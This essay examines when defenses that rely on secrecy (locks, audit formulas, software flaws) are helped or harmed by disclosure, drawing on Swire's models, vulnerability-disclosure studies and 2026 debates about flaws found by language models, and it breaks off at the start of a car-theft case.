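# How AI Assistants Should Treat Defenses That Depend on Being Little Known

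## When keeping a defense quiet helps, and when it does not

People ask AI assistants about the ways locks, tests and alarms fail. For example, someone might write: "I have read that thieves know a trick for opening my model of bicycle lock. What is the trick, and should I buy another lock?" The writer probably owns the lock and, on learning of the flaw, could quickly replace it. But a thief could send the same message, and the assistant couldn't tell the two apart from the text alone. If few thieves know the trick, their ignorance helps protect everyone else who owns that lock, and a full answer may weaken that protection.

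Such a lock is, at least in part, an obscurity-based defense, a protection that loses some or all of its strength when the people it guards against learn how it works or that it exists. Other examples are an unpublished chip design, a questionnaire that psychologists use to detect feigned illness, and a code phrase that a person in danger can say to a stranger.

Nearly every defense, including the best, keeps something secret, so it matters what the secret is. A secret method is how a defense works, and every copy of the defense shares it. A secret key is a value, such as a password or the combination of a safe, that one owner can easily change. If a burglar learns the combination of one safe, its owner can set a new one, but if burglars learn a way around the mechanism, every safe of that model becomes vulnerable at once. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center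 for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons for relying on secret keys. First, people can use different keys in different places and at different times, which limits the damage when one gets out, whereas methods are hard to vary. Second, if a machine picks the key at random, its owner can calculate how much guessing an attacker will need. A combination of four random digits takes about 5,000 tries to guess on average. Nobody can calculate this for a secret method, because nobody knows how likely a given burglar is to think of it.

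The question for assistants mainly concerns defenses that depend on a method being little known. Methods get written down in repair manuals, forum posts and court records, which assistants are good at finding and explaining. An assistant couldn't have learned a password that someone chose well last week, because no text available to the assistant contains it.

### Designing as if the enemy knows

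The preference for keys goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The telegraph had multiplied the messages that armies needed to protect, and field units could not safely carry large codebooks that the enemy might capture. Kerckhoffs's second rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. His third rule makes this workable by requiring that correspondents be able to change the key at will. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system". The security researcher Steven Bellovin has repeated a former US National Security Agency official's remark that designers there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

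Both the principle and the maxim are advice to designers to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy has the plans. They do not require anyone to publish the plans. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since attackers must first figure out how it works. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, because it gives owners a false sense of security and because decades of experience suggest that closed practices make designs worse over time. CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, similarly says that obscurity "actually works in many cases", but that vendors and operators should not make it their primary protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also advises that a system's security should not depend on keeping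 its implementation secret.

Sometimes a defender has no key to rely on. Princeton CITP gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean in wartime. The navy cannot encrypt the ship, so its only option is to hide the route, and it does so even though the route is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs warned against.

The phrase "security through obscurity", now used to criticize such secrets, began as a joke in one version of a disputed history. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used an operating system called the Incompatible Timesharing System say they coined it in opposition to the users of Multics, a rival system down the hall that took security far more seriously. They were making fun of their own poor documentation and obscure commands. By the time visitors had worked out how to make trouble, the story went, they felt part of the community and no longer wanted to.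 The programmers recall one deliberate use of obscurity. When a user typed the command for altering the running system, the screen displayed a slightly different command, and anyone who typed the displayed version set a flag that blocked all later alterations.

People argued about whether to keep a defense's weaknesses quiet long before computers. In 1851 the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs showed the public how to pick the best locks of the day. Some people feared that this would educate criminals, but Hobbs replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them." Whether criminals already know a lock's weaknesses is a question of fact, and the answer can differ from lock to lock.

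### The covered pit

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when secrecy helps a defense. Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire thought that both groups understood their own work, and he wanted to know how the two kinds of work differed.

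The main example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) is a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. A trespasser may well fall in on a first visit, but one who jumps clear will step around the pit on the way out and on every later visit. Even if a trespasser falls in, companions may see it happen, or the trespasser may survive and radio the location to friends, who may post it on the internet, and after that everyone walks around the pit.

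The defender can respond by digging several pits, so that a trespasser who knows about one falls into the next. It works even better to fill in some pits between attacks and dig others in unpredictable places, so that attackers can't rely on an old map. Swire describes both as ways to turn each attack back into a first-time attack, one by someone who has learned nothing from earlier attempts, their own or other people's. Moving the pits also makes part of the secret method something like a secret key, because everyone can know that there are pits as long as nobody knows where they are now.

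Swire expected secrecy to last longer for surveillance than for traps. A burglar discovers a hidden pit by falling into it, but can walk past a hidden camera ten times and learn nothing, provided that the owner keeps the recordings private.

From such cases Swire draws three factors that decide how useful it is to hide a defense as it stands today:

1. whether attackers are attacking for the first time or repeatedly;
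2. how much an attacker can learn from an attack;
3. how far attackers can pass on what they learn to other attackers.

Swire adds that all three factors can be reduced to one, how far an attack is a first-time attack. All three count against secrecy for firewalls, the programs that filter traffic into a network. A hacker can easily send thousands of probes, can tell at once when one gets through, and can win admiration by telling others. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month, so a trick that worked only the first ten times would be of little use. Secrecy does no more for mass-market software, because anyone who breaks one copy may have learned how to break all of them. Swire compares such software with video games, whose hidden shortcuts appear on fan websites almost as soon as a game goes on sale.

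The three factors describe a defense at one moment, but Swire's model also covers how a defense changes over the years. Attackers who prod the path with sticks teach the defender to use a stronger cover, and a software company that knows hackers will publicize its mistakes has a reason to fix them. Openness can therefore weaken a defense today and strengthen it later. How soon the defense improves depends on whether anybody can repair it. A software company can send out a correction overnight, but a bicycle lock stays as it is until its owner buys another.

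### What a disclosure does for each side

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures into a table by two variables. The help-the-attacker effect is how much a disclosure teaches attackers that they did not already know and would not soon have found out. The help-the-defender effect is how much it lets defenders repair, avoid or replace the weak defense. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases.

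| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: telling people changes little either way | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, or tell chosen defenders only |

Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, assume that publishing a flaw tells attackers little, leads to better designs, and spreads the better defense to others who need it. Swire argues that in practice one or more of these assumptions often fails, so secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates allow. An army is in the opposite position. It can check who its own people are and order them to put a new defense in place, so it gains nothing by telling the world about a weakness. Disclosure does more good when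 a product has many users, nobody can tell only the honest ones about a flaw, and no one can order them to install a fix.

No registry lists bicycle owners, so any announcement that reaches them will also reach thieves. If few thieves know the trick for opening the lock, it belongs in the information-sharing corner, where telling people does considerable harm as well as considerable good. Organizations usually handle this by sharing within a closed circle, such as the information-sharing centers that some industries run for their members. An assistant talking to an unknown person has no such circle.

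The public-domain corner of the table seems the easiest, since a fact that everyone already has can do no further damage. Swire's article lists "The Enlargement of the Public Domain in a World of Search Engines" among the matters that bear on whether disclosure helps attackers. If a search brings up a fact in seconds, attackers would find it anyway, and repeating it tells them little. On that reasoning, better search tools move facts from the bottom row of the table to the top.

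But some public information is hard to use because it is scattered. A fact on page 40 of a service manual may be useless without another from a hobbyist's video. Aggregation means bringing such facts together so that the whole can be used. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article on what the press and government agencies reveal to terrorists, defines information as sensitive if it might be useful to terrorists and they would find it considerably harder, or impossible, to assemble on their own. By that definition, a collection can be sensitive even if no single item in it is.

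Swire's three factors help explain how an assistant differs from a search engine here. With an assistant, a beginner can start with what earlier thieves have written about the lock, so fewer attacks are first-time attacks. Someone whose attempt failed can describe what happened and ask for the likely reason, and so learn more from the failure. The third factor is communication among attackers. Swire's hackers used bulletin boards, which a newcomer had to find, join and understand. An assistant can pass on what such a community has posted to someone who has never heard of it, in their own language and at a level they can follow.

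When an assistant explains how to get around a little-known defense, it helps the honest owner as well as the attacker. How much it helps depends on uplift, which is what a person can do with an assistant beyond what they could do with a search engine and other ordinary sources. Uplift is close to zero for a trick that fills the first page of search results, but it can be large when the material is scattered or technical.

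A private answer from an AI assistant is worse for defenders than publication in one way, because it reaches only one person. The lock's manufacturer, a journalist or a consumer group can read a forum post, and any of them may start the repairs that Swire's dynamic model depends on. If the only person who sees the answer is a thief, no defender learns anything from it.

### An invented example with numbers

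A little arithmetic shows how sharply the verdict can change. The figures that follow are invented, and they describe no real lock. Suppose that

yearly thefts = thieves × share who know the method × thefts each × share of targets unprotected.

A city has 200 thieves. At first, 5% of them know the trick, each of those thieves uses it to steal four bicycles a year, and no owner has a better lock. That makes 200 × 0.05 × 4 × 1 = 40 thefts a year.

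Now a newspaper explains the trick. The share of thieves who know it rises to 50%, and 60% of owners fit a better lock, which leaves 40% of the targets unprotected. The result is 200 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.4 = 160 thefts. Thefts rose fourfold despite the better locks because the number of thieves who knew the trick grew tenfold. Disclosure would reduce thefts only if the unprotected share fell below 10%, and it is rare for nine in ten owners of a product to act on a warning.

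If instead 80% of thieves already know a trick, there are 640 thefts a year before the article. Afterwards 85% know it, the same 60% of owners fit a better lock, and thefts fall to 272. About 6% of owners fitting one would be enough to offset the increase in thieves who know the trick. In general, disclosure reduces thefts when the share of unprotected owners shrinks by a larger factor than the share of thieves who know the trick grows.

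An assistant deals with one person at a time, so the effect of a single answer also matters. Telling one more thief the trick directly adds four thefts a year in either city. Offsetting them would take new locks for about 9% of all owners where ten thieves already know the trick, but only about 0.6% where 160 do.

The formula leaves out time. Thieves can use a trick the day they hear of it, while owners take months to replace their locks, so the first year after a disclosure may look much worse than the third. There is evidence of a similar head start with software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure sped up attacks and spread them more widely. Secrets also leak. If half of the thieves would have learned the trick within a couple of years anyway, without any owner finding out, the fair comparison for the newspaper's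 160 thefts is 400, not 40. The definition of the help-the-attacker effect includes the words "would not soon have found" for this reason.

The formula also depends on the assumption that a thief who meets a better lock gives up. If the thief tries another bicycle instead, the better lock still protects its owner, but the city as a whole gains less, and the case for disclosure weakens.

### Who finds the flaw first

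In the example, the trick is already circulating. When nobody has yet found a defense's flaw, the outcome depends heavily on who finds it first. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) built what they describe as the first game-theoretic model of this question. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and here the choice is which system to search for flaws.

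The simplest version has two hackers and two systems. Each hacker is either good, and reports a flaw so that someone can fix it, or bad, and exploits or sells it. Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one costs *k*. When both hackers pick the same system, each one's chance of winning depends on skill. Good and bad hackers have the same spread of skill, and the only difference between them is that a bad hacker gains more from a flaw. A hacker therefore chooses the closed system only if the improvement in the chance of winning, multiplied by the reward, is at least *k*.

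Suppose, as an invented example, that a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and that the cost is 3. The bad hacker will take on the closed system if doing so raises the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, because 3 divided by 10 is 0.3. The good hacker needs 75 points. Bad hackers are therefore over-represented among those who attack the closed system, and whoever breaks it first is more likely to be bad than whoever first breaks the open system. Park and Park prove this for two hackers whenever the bad hacker's reward is at least twice the cost. For many hackers and many systems, they prove the stronger result that open systems have a higher overall chance of being broken first by a good hacker and a lower overall chance of being broken first by a bad one. That result requires a large enough pool of hackers, and the part about bad hackers also requires them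 to be more common among those with the most to gain.

If the cost of examining a closed system is very high compared with the reward, however, the system may not be worth anyone's trouble, and then hiding it works. With a cost of 6 in the same invented case, the good hacker would need an improvement of 150 percentage points, which is impossible, and the bad one would need 60. Many small and dull defenses probably survive in this way. An assistant can remove this protection by lowering the cost. As it falls from 6 to 3, bad hackers arrive while good ones mostly stay away. At a cost of 1, the threshold is 10 points for bad hackers and 25 for good ones, so good hackers have reason to look as well. On this reading, the middle range of costs is the dangerous one, though the two thresholds cannot capture how the equilibrium would shift as hackers moved.

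The proof's assumptions suit software better than other things. In the model, good hackers help because their reports lead to repairs, so their discoveries protect no one if the defense can't be repaired. Park and Park also note that the result does not necessarily hold if everyone must pay to examine open systems, although they expect open systems to be safer in practice even then.

### Objections from people who break software

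Swire posted a draft of the 2004 article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list on which researchers publish security flaws, where it was poorly received. Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw (Aitel, 2004, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*). He objected above all to its comparisons with the physical world, because an owner knows whether a thief took a chair today but may not know whether a hacker copied a file.

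Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze the program for good, and wrote that a hacker with a single copy would find it too risky to experiment. Aitel also disputed this example in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), arguing that researchers control the program they are studying and can always restore it to an earlier state, so one copy is enough for any number of attempts. Aitel thought Swire had confused breaking into somebody else's network with what researchers mean by "attacking" a program, which is analyzing it at leisure on their own machines.

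Swire conceded that the example could be better written and pointed out that hackers sometimes lack continuous access, as when the software runs on someone else's system. But his main answer was that Aitel's objection supported his point, because a program that anyone can attack as often as they like is the clearest case of a defense that secrecy cannot protect. Swire seems right. Aitel's correction rules out mass-market software as something a hidden trap might guard, but it does not change the rule about repeated attacks. It also suggests a useful test for other defenses: whether an attacker can take a copy home and practice. A bicycle thief can do this by buying the same lock, while someone who faces a psychological examination usually cannot rehearse with the examiner.

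*Security & Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) gives three reasons to keep comparing computer security with physical security. First, a single account of when secrecy works improves our understanding. Second, non-specialist officials and managers need a rough guide to what they should disclose. Third, the comparison shows why openness is more often right for networked computers than for fences and gates. It is therefore also a reason not to apply computing's slogan against secrecy to other fields. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* makes a related point about AI research, where people had begun to borrow the vocabulary of software disclosure. It observes that concepts from computer security are especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full publication.

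Another member of the list asked what use a safe would be with its code written on the door. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) answered that the article plainly says passwords and similar secrets should stay secret. Swire started from Kerckhoffs's principle and described the whole article as an attempt to find out how far the principle generalizes.

Barry Fitzgerald doubted that the two camps were as far apart as Swire claimed. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Fitzgerald (2004) explained that free-software licenses require disclosure only to people who receive the program, so someone who writes a program and never distributes it need not disclose anything. The movement holds that people should be able to understand and modify what they have. Civilians do not own Trident missiles, so keeping the plans secret does not violate that principle. Swire called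 the critique thoughtful and promised to think about it. By the same principle, the owner of a bicycle lock, who paid for it and relies on it, has a claim to the facts about it whatever the effect on the number of thefts.

The most damaging practical objection came from outside the list. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security writer Adam Shostack admired the article but argued that the amount attackers learn from each attack is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who guesses too low makes bad decisions, expecting attackers to need weeks. Shostack added that information about flaws moves through an underground market as well as public and restricted ones, and that it is hard to know how good the underground market is. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. Aitel had a similar complaint about testability, and the article does rank its factors only as high or low.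 In the invented city, the decision depended on whether 5% or 80% of thieves knew the trick, a figure that neither a lock maker nor an assistant can look up. Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, later told the list that many of its comments had been helpful.

### Rules that people might game

Some defenses that rely on obscurity are rules for making decisions. The US tax agency scores returns to choose which ones to audit and keeps both the formula and the scores secret, arguing that cheats would otherwise adjust their returns to score below the audit threshold. Credit bureaus and insurers give similar reasons for secrecy. American freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if disclosure could help people get around the law. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and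 Algorithmic Secrecy* that officials and companies overstate this danger when they use it as a blanket reason for secrecy.

Cofone and Strandburg say a person games a rule by improving the chance of a good decision without becoming more deserving of it. This is possible only because decision makers use proxies, which are observable things that stand in for what they want to know. For example, a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime if released. Nobody can observe that, so a program that advises the board predicts the likelihood of a new arrest from features such as earlier arrests, past employment and behavior in prison. A prisoner who learns that the program predicts arrests cannot use that to game it, because the designer chooses what the program predicts. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that agencies should generally disclose that choice, which also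 lets the public debate whether arrests are a fair measure of violence.

The features give people more opportunity to game the program, but only a limited one. A prisoner cannot undo earlier arrests and usually cannot reach the database to falsify them. Other features, such as a home address or a drug addiction, are very hard to change. When a program combines many features in a complicated way, gaming it requires understanding the combination and changing several things together, which most people will find too much trouble. Some of what looks like gaming is also welcome, because a prisoner who behaves better because good behavior counts may have become a better candidate for release.

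Secrecy does matter for a narrower set of rules, those whose proxy is easy to fake and only loosely connected to what it is meant to detect. Cofone and Strandburg use the polygraph, or lie detector, as their example. It measures blood pressure, breathing and sweat, which change for many reasons besides lying. The test assumes that people cannot control these responses, but they can reportedly learn to do so with comparatively little effort. Keeping that quiet may preserve some of the polygraph's usefulness for a while, but it does not help honest people who get a bad reading because they are nervous.

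Cofone and Strandburg were thinking of people who had to work out a rule for themselves. An assistant can explain a scoring formula and help plan the coordinated changes that they expected most people to find too hard, so complexity protects a rule less than it did when they wrote. The difficulty of making the changes protects it about as much as before, because an explanation doesn't make it easier to move house or recover from an addiction. They note that a decision maker who fears gaming can keep the rule secret or invest in one that is harder to game. Assistants weaken secrecy in particular, so investing in a better rule looks more worthwhile than it did in 2019.

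## Software flaws: what happens after publication

People have published software flaws for decades, and researchers have counted the attacks that followed. Software therefore gives us unusually good evidence on whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, which is the question behind Swire's table.

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell nobody, publish everything about it at once, or tell the product's maker first and the public later. Publishing everything at once, sometimes with a working exploit, is called full disclosure. Telling the maker first is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed delay before publication, often 90 days, is called an embargo. Security researchers generally prefer coordinated disclosure. Hall and colleagues explain that the private warning lets the maker prepare a fix before the flaw is widely known, and the later publication informs everyone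 the flaw affects.

*Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, by Nizovtsev and Thursby, sets out the two main arguments that supporters make for full disclosure. The first is that users configure their systems differently, so announcing a problem without details does not tell them how to protect themselves. The second is that makers rush products to market with too little testing, and public embarrassment gives them a reason to test more. The obvious objection is that attackers get the details before anyone has a fix.

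### Attacks that start sooner and end sooner

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, business-school professors Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found that full disclosure gives attackers a head start. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, generated by intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, all clients of one US security company. These systems watch a network and raise an alarm when traffic looks like a known attack, so the alerts include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Mitra and Ransbotham combined the alerts with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of flaws, and compared flaws that finders had published in full with flaws that finders had first reported privately. For the risk of a first attack, they used a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event is on a given day if it has not happened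 yet.

After full disclosure, a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day, and attacks eventually reached more firms. Attacks started sooner but also ended sooner, so their total number stayed about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier version of the study, describes the increase in firms attacked as slight and reports slightly fewer attacks overall.

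In an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra reason that the attacks ended early because attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so full disclosure must have hurried defenders too. They say that their results do not necessarily favor limited disclosure. According to notes on a 2011 talk, published on the blog rud.is, an audience member who asked a question was told that the data did not support immediate disclosure of all flaws either.

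Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers choose moments when defenders are overloaded. That finding matters more now that AI has multiplied the number of reports. But nobody chose the kind of disclosure at random. Finders may have published the easier or more exciting flaws in full, and those would probably have attracted attackers faster anyway.

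Publishing a working exploit appears to do more harm than publishing a description. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a report by the security research firm Cyentia, covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses data from nearly 500 organizations. Cyentia found that when exploit code came out before the fix, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organizations also took about 10 days longer to repair these flaws than other flaws, and the signatures that let security products recognize the attacks arrived later. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, although part of that difference may be because people write code for flaws that attackers already want.

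Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites older research that found a similar pattern. Intrusions were relatively rare while only a description of a flaw circulated, and rose dramatically once tools for exploiting it appeared. An assistant can turn a description into a tool, so this difference matters for what it should write.

### Would someone else have found it?

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, asked whether well-meaning people should spend so much effort looking for flaws. The answer depends on rediscovery, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw.

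Suppose a well-meaning finder reports a flaw, and the maker releases a fix and an announcement together. Attackers read the announcement and go after the many machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Call the damage *C*pub. If the finder stays silent, no damage follows unless someone else finds the flaw. If an attacker finds it, there is a period of private exploitation, with damage *C*priv, until somebody notices, and then the public attacks follow as before. Rescorla assumed that every rediscovery would be by an attacker, which favors disclosure. With *p* as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected damage only if

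*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If, to invent figures, public attacks cost 100 and private ones 20, then *p* must exceed 100/120, or about 83%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether programs run out of flaws. If finders are noticeably reducing the number of flaws left in a program, discoveries should slow as it ages, and each remaining flaw has a fair chance of being found. If there are so many flaws that discoveries never slow, two people will seldom find the same one. Using a government database from May 2003, Rescorla followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear slowdown in any of them.

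The estimate most favorable to disclosure comes from pooling 1,391 flaws and ignoring biases that exaggerate the slowdown in discovery. By that estimate, half of all flaws would be found in roughly three years. (The paper's text says 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while its fitted curve implies 2.8.) On the fitted curve, a particular flaw has about a 22% chance of being found within a year and a 6% chance within 90 days.

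Even if somebody eventually finds every flaw, most people would rather suffer an attack later than now. Rescorla allowed for this by discounting future damage, as economists do with money. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more damaging than discovery by a well-meaning finder. At 12% a year, it has to be about 52% more damaging. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, since attackers who use a secret flaw heavily tend to reveal it. He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

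Later evidence also suggested that rediscovery is rare. A 2017 analysis estimated that someone else has about a 5.7% chance per year of finding a given secret flaw, and that flaws are publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. At 5.7% a year, only about 1.4% of flaws would be found again during a 90-day embargo. Such figures make embargoes look safe, and they also support the case of governments that want to keep flaws for their own use.

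Nizovtsev and Thursby view publication more favorably because they allow for makers being slow to act. In their model, if a finder tells only the maker, the flaw may stay open indefinitely while attackers discover it one by one. Publication brings a burst of attacks, but the burst forces the maker to release a fix, which ends the danger. If there are *B* attackers, each attacking one of *W* users, the average user's expected loss from the burst is about *B*/*W* times the damage of one attack. That can be less than the loss from years of scattered attacks. Rescorla leaves this benefit out of his calculation by assuming that the fix arrives with the announcement. Nizovtsev and Thursby recommend giving makers reasons to release fixes sooner, which would give finders less reason to publish.

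Rescorla's estimate also assumes that people find flaws in no particular order, because different researchers examine different parts of a program. If everyone found flaws in the same order, Rescorla notes, a finder who kept quiet should expect someone else to find the flaw soon. Researchers who use the same AI assistant may find flaws in a more similar order than researchers did in 2003.

### When many people ask the same model

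In late April 2026, open-source maintainers began to argue about this on oss-security, a public mailing list. Jeremy Stanley coordinates the handling of security reports for several large projects, which researchers using language models were flooding with reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) admitted to being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws.

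Jacob Bachmeyer argued that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known" because an assistant will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions. Peter Gutmann (2026), replying under the same title, had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus gave at least partly different answers when asked the same thing at different times. Gutmann was unsure whether this made the situation better or worse.

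The variation Gutmann noticed in the answers makes any one stranger less likely to find a particular flaw, but it also means that a crowd covers more of the program. Suppose a single search has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If 50 people each run one independent search, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The only direct evidence in the thread came in a later reply, where Bachmeyer (2026) quoted Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team. Lang said that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while embargoes were still running. Lang gave no count, so this report cannot replace the old estimate of 5.7% a year. It does show that the estimate, which was based on human finders, may be far too low for flaws that a model can find.

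A participant called ROI AI disputed the claim. ROI AI (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against duplicates, because Bachmeyer pointed out that many projects no longer answer poor machine-written reports, so silence does not show that a report was original. After the project made one serious report public, ROI AI also wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. This is a real drawback of dropping embargoes, since a finder who expects immediate publication may go elsewhere or say nothing.

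Stanley summed up the first two days of discussion. Handling so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes anyway, and developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with fixes. Working in the open would also let many more people help. Colleagues countered that some business contracts forbid AI companies to reuse what customers type, and that new material takes about six months to reach a model's training, longer than the projects' 90-day maximum embargo. AI searches are also slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the flaw may amount to saying that anyone can find anything with enough time and money.

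The training delay addresses the worry that a model will learn a secret from one user and repeat it to another, but not Bachmeyer's concern that two people might independently ask the same model to examine the same public code. The cost of searching is a better reply to that concern, but it weakens as models get cheaper and more capable.

Still, a flaw is not public just because one other person has found it. Suppose a project needs 60 days to fix a flaw in private but only 15 in the open, and that a public flaw allows 10 units of damage a day until it is fixed. Working in the open then allows 150 units of damage. Under an embargo, a lone attacker who knew the flaw from the first day and did 1 unit of damage a day would do only 60. Dropping the embargo reduces the damage if the attackers who already know the flaw can together do more than 2.5 units a day, or if volunteers can cut the open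 repair to 5 days, which lowers the total to 50. These figures are invented, but they show why Bachmeyer stressed that embargoes delay repairs. The argument against embargoes depends on that delay as much as on rediscovery.

Faster repairs also carry risks. Lucas Holt asked people who publish AI-found flaws to include a possible fix instead of leaving the work to a volunteer. May (2026) replied that a simple fix that looks good can hide a serious security problem, citing a 2006 change to encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux.

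Stanley decided for the time being to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. By May others seemed to be moving in the same direction. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses. These changes affect whether a project keeps a flaw found by AI secret at all, and don't shorten the customary 90 days by a set amount.

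### Whether attacks have sped up

The fullest 2026 figures come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studied Project Glasswing. Through this project, Anthropic gave selected US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding flaws. Compared with Chinese firms, which could not use the model, these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. But the number that attackers exploited within three months did not change significantly, staying at about 6.5 a month. The share exploited fell because companies disclosed more flaws.

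This is encouraging for disclosure, since over a hundred extra announcements a month did not bring a matching rise in attacks. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that benefit them most. But the attack counts are small enough that they could hide a moderate rise, and attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Public exploit code kept pace with disclosures, so attackers had more to work with, even if they left most of it unused.

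Mosk looked at flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers exploited before or after publication. For the Glasswing companies, the median time from publication to the first public evidence of an attack was zero days, because attackers were already using 57% of these flaws at publication. The median was 6 days for 26 other large firms outside China and 17 days for the rest of the industry outside China. The attacks may have begun before anyone learned of them. Mosk could not yet estimate whether the interval has shortened since the project began, because only five of the Glasswing companies' flaws from that period were first exploited within the 90 days after publication.

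Models can help turn flaws into exploits. Mosk cites a benchmark of 898 real flaws in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. The delay between a flaw's publication and a working exploit once depended on scarce human skill, but it increasingly depends on which models attackers can use and what those models will write.

Software makers already had trouble fixing flaws within the 90-day embargo. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to software makers and records when each maker receives a report and when a fix comes out. Before the Glasswing companies had the model, they fixed about 28% of these flaws within 90 days. Their repairs did not slow once they began finding many more flaws themselves, but Anthropic said its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk warns that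 repairing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the bottleneck.

A released fix protects only the people who install it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a collection of reusable Java software that other projects build on. Makers often release a fix quietly and announce the flaw later, which gives those projects a chance to update before attackers hear of the flaw. Most of the projects adopted the fix only after the announcement. Publication therefore helps defenders even when a fix is already available, because they learn that the update matters.

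### What an assistant should say before and after a fix

The most delicate request comes from someone who has just found a flaw unknown to the software's maker, perhaps with the assistant's help. The assistant can help write a clear private report, suggest a fix for the maintainers to check, and explain the usual embargo. It should also warn that other people using similar models may find the same flaw, so the report shouldn't wait, especially if rediscovery is likely. It should not turn the finding into a working attack for a stranger, because most attackers may still not know the flaw even when the chance of rediscovery is high.

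When a flaw is public but has no fix, people who use the software need to know which versions are affected, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and which feature to switch off in the meantime. An assistant that repeats these facts from the maker's announcement teaches attackers little. Writing an exploit would teach them much more, and ordinary users do not need one to switch off a feature. Some security staff do need an exploit to test their own systems, and an assistant that refuses to write one because it cannot tell who is asking will sometimes fail them.

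Once a fix exists, the assistant should urge the user to install it and explain what the flaw allowed. Attackers can study the fix to learn what it changed, while many users won't install it until someone tells them why they should. A ready-made exploit can still do harm while many machines remain unrepaired, and how long that lasts varies greatly. Cyentia found that organizations took about 22 days to reach a given stage in repairing flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but more than 900 days for Linux or SAP's business software. Providing exploit code a month after a fix comes out may therefore be low-risk for one product and high-risk for another.

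## Locks and cars: when a known weakness becomes widely known

A software maker can offer its fix to every customer at once, but when the weakness is in a lock or a car, each owner may have to make an appointment with a locksmith or a dealer. The thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars in the United States from 2021 onward show what can happen before the cars are fixed. These thefts are unusually well measured because insurers and police were already counting car thefts.

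Many of these cars lacked an engine immobilizer, which keeps the engine from starting without the right coded key. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021), a bulletin based on American insurance claims, immobilizers were standard on 26% of the two makers' 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other makers combined. The news site dot.LA also found articles and forum threads, written before the thefts became a trend on TikTok, that pointed out how easy the cars were to steal.

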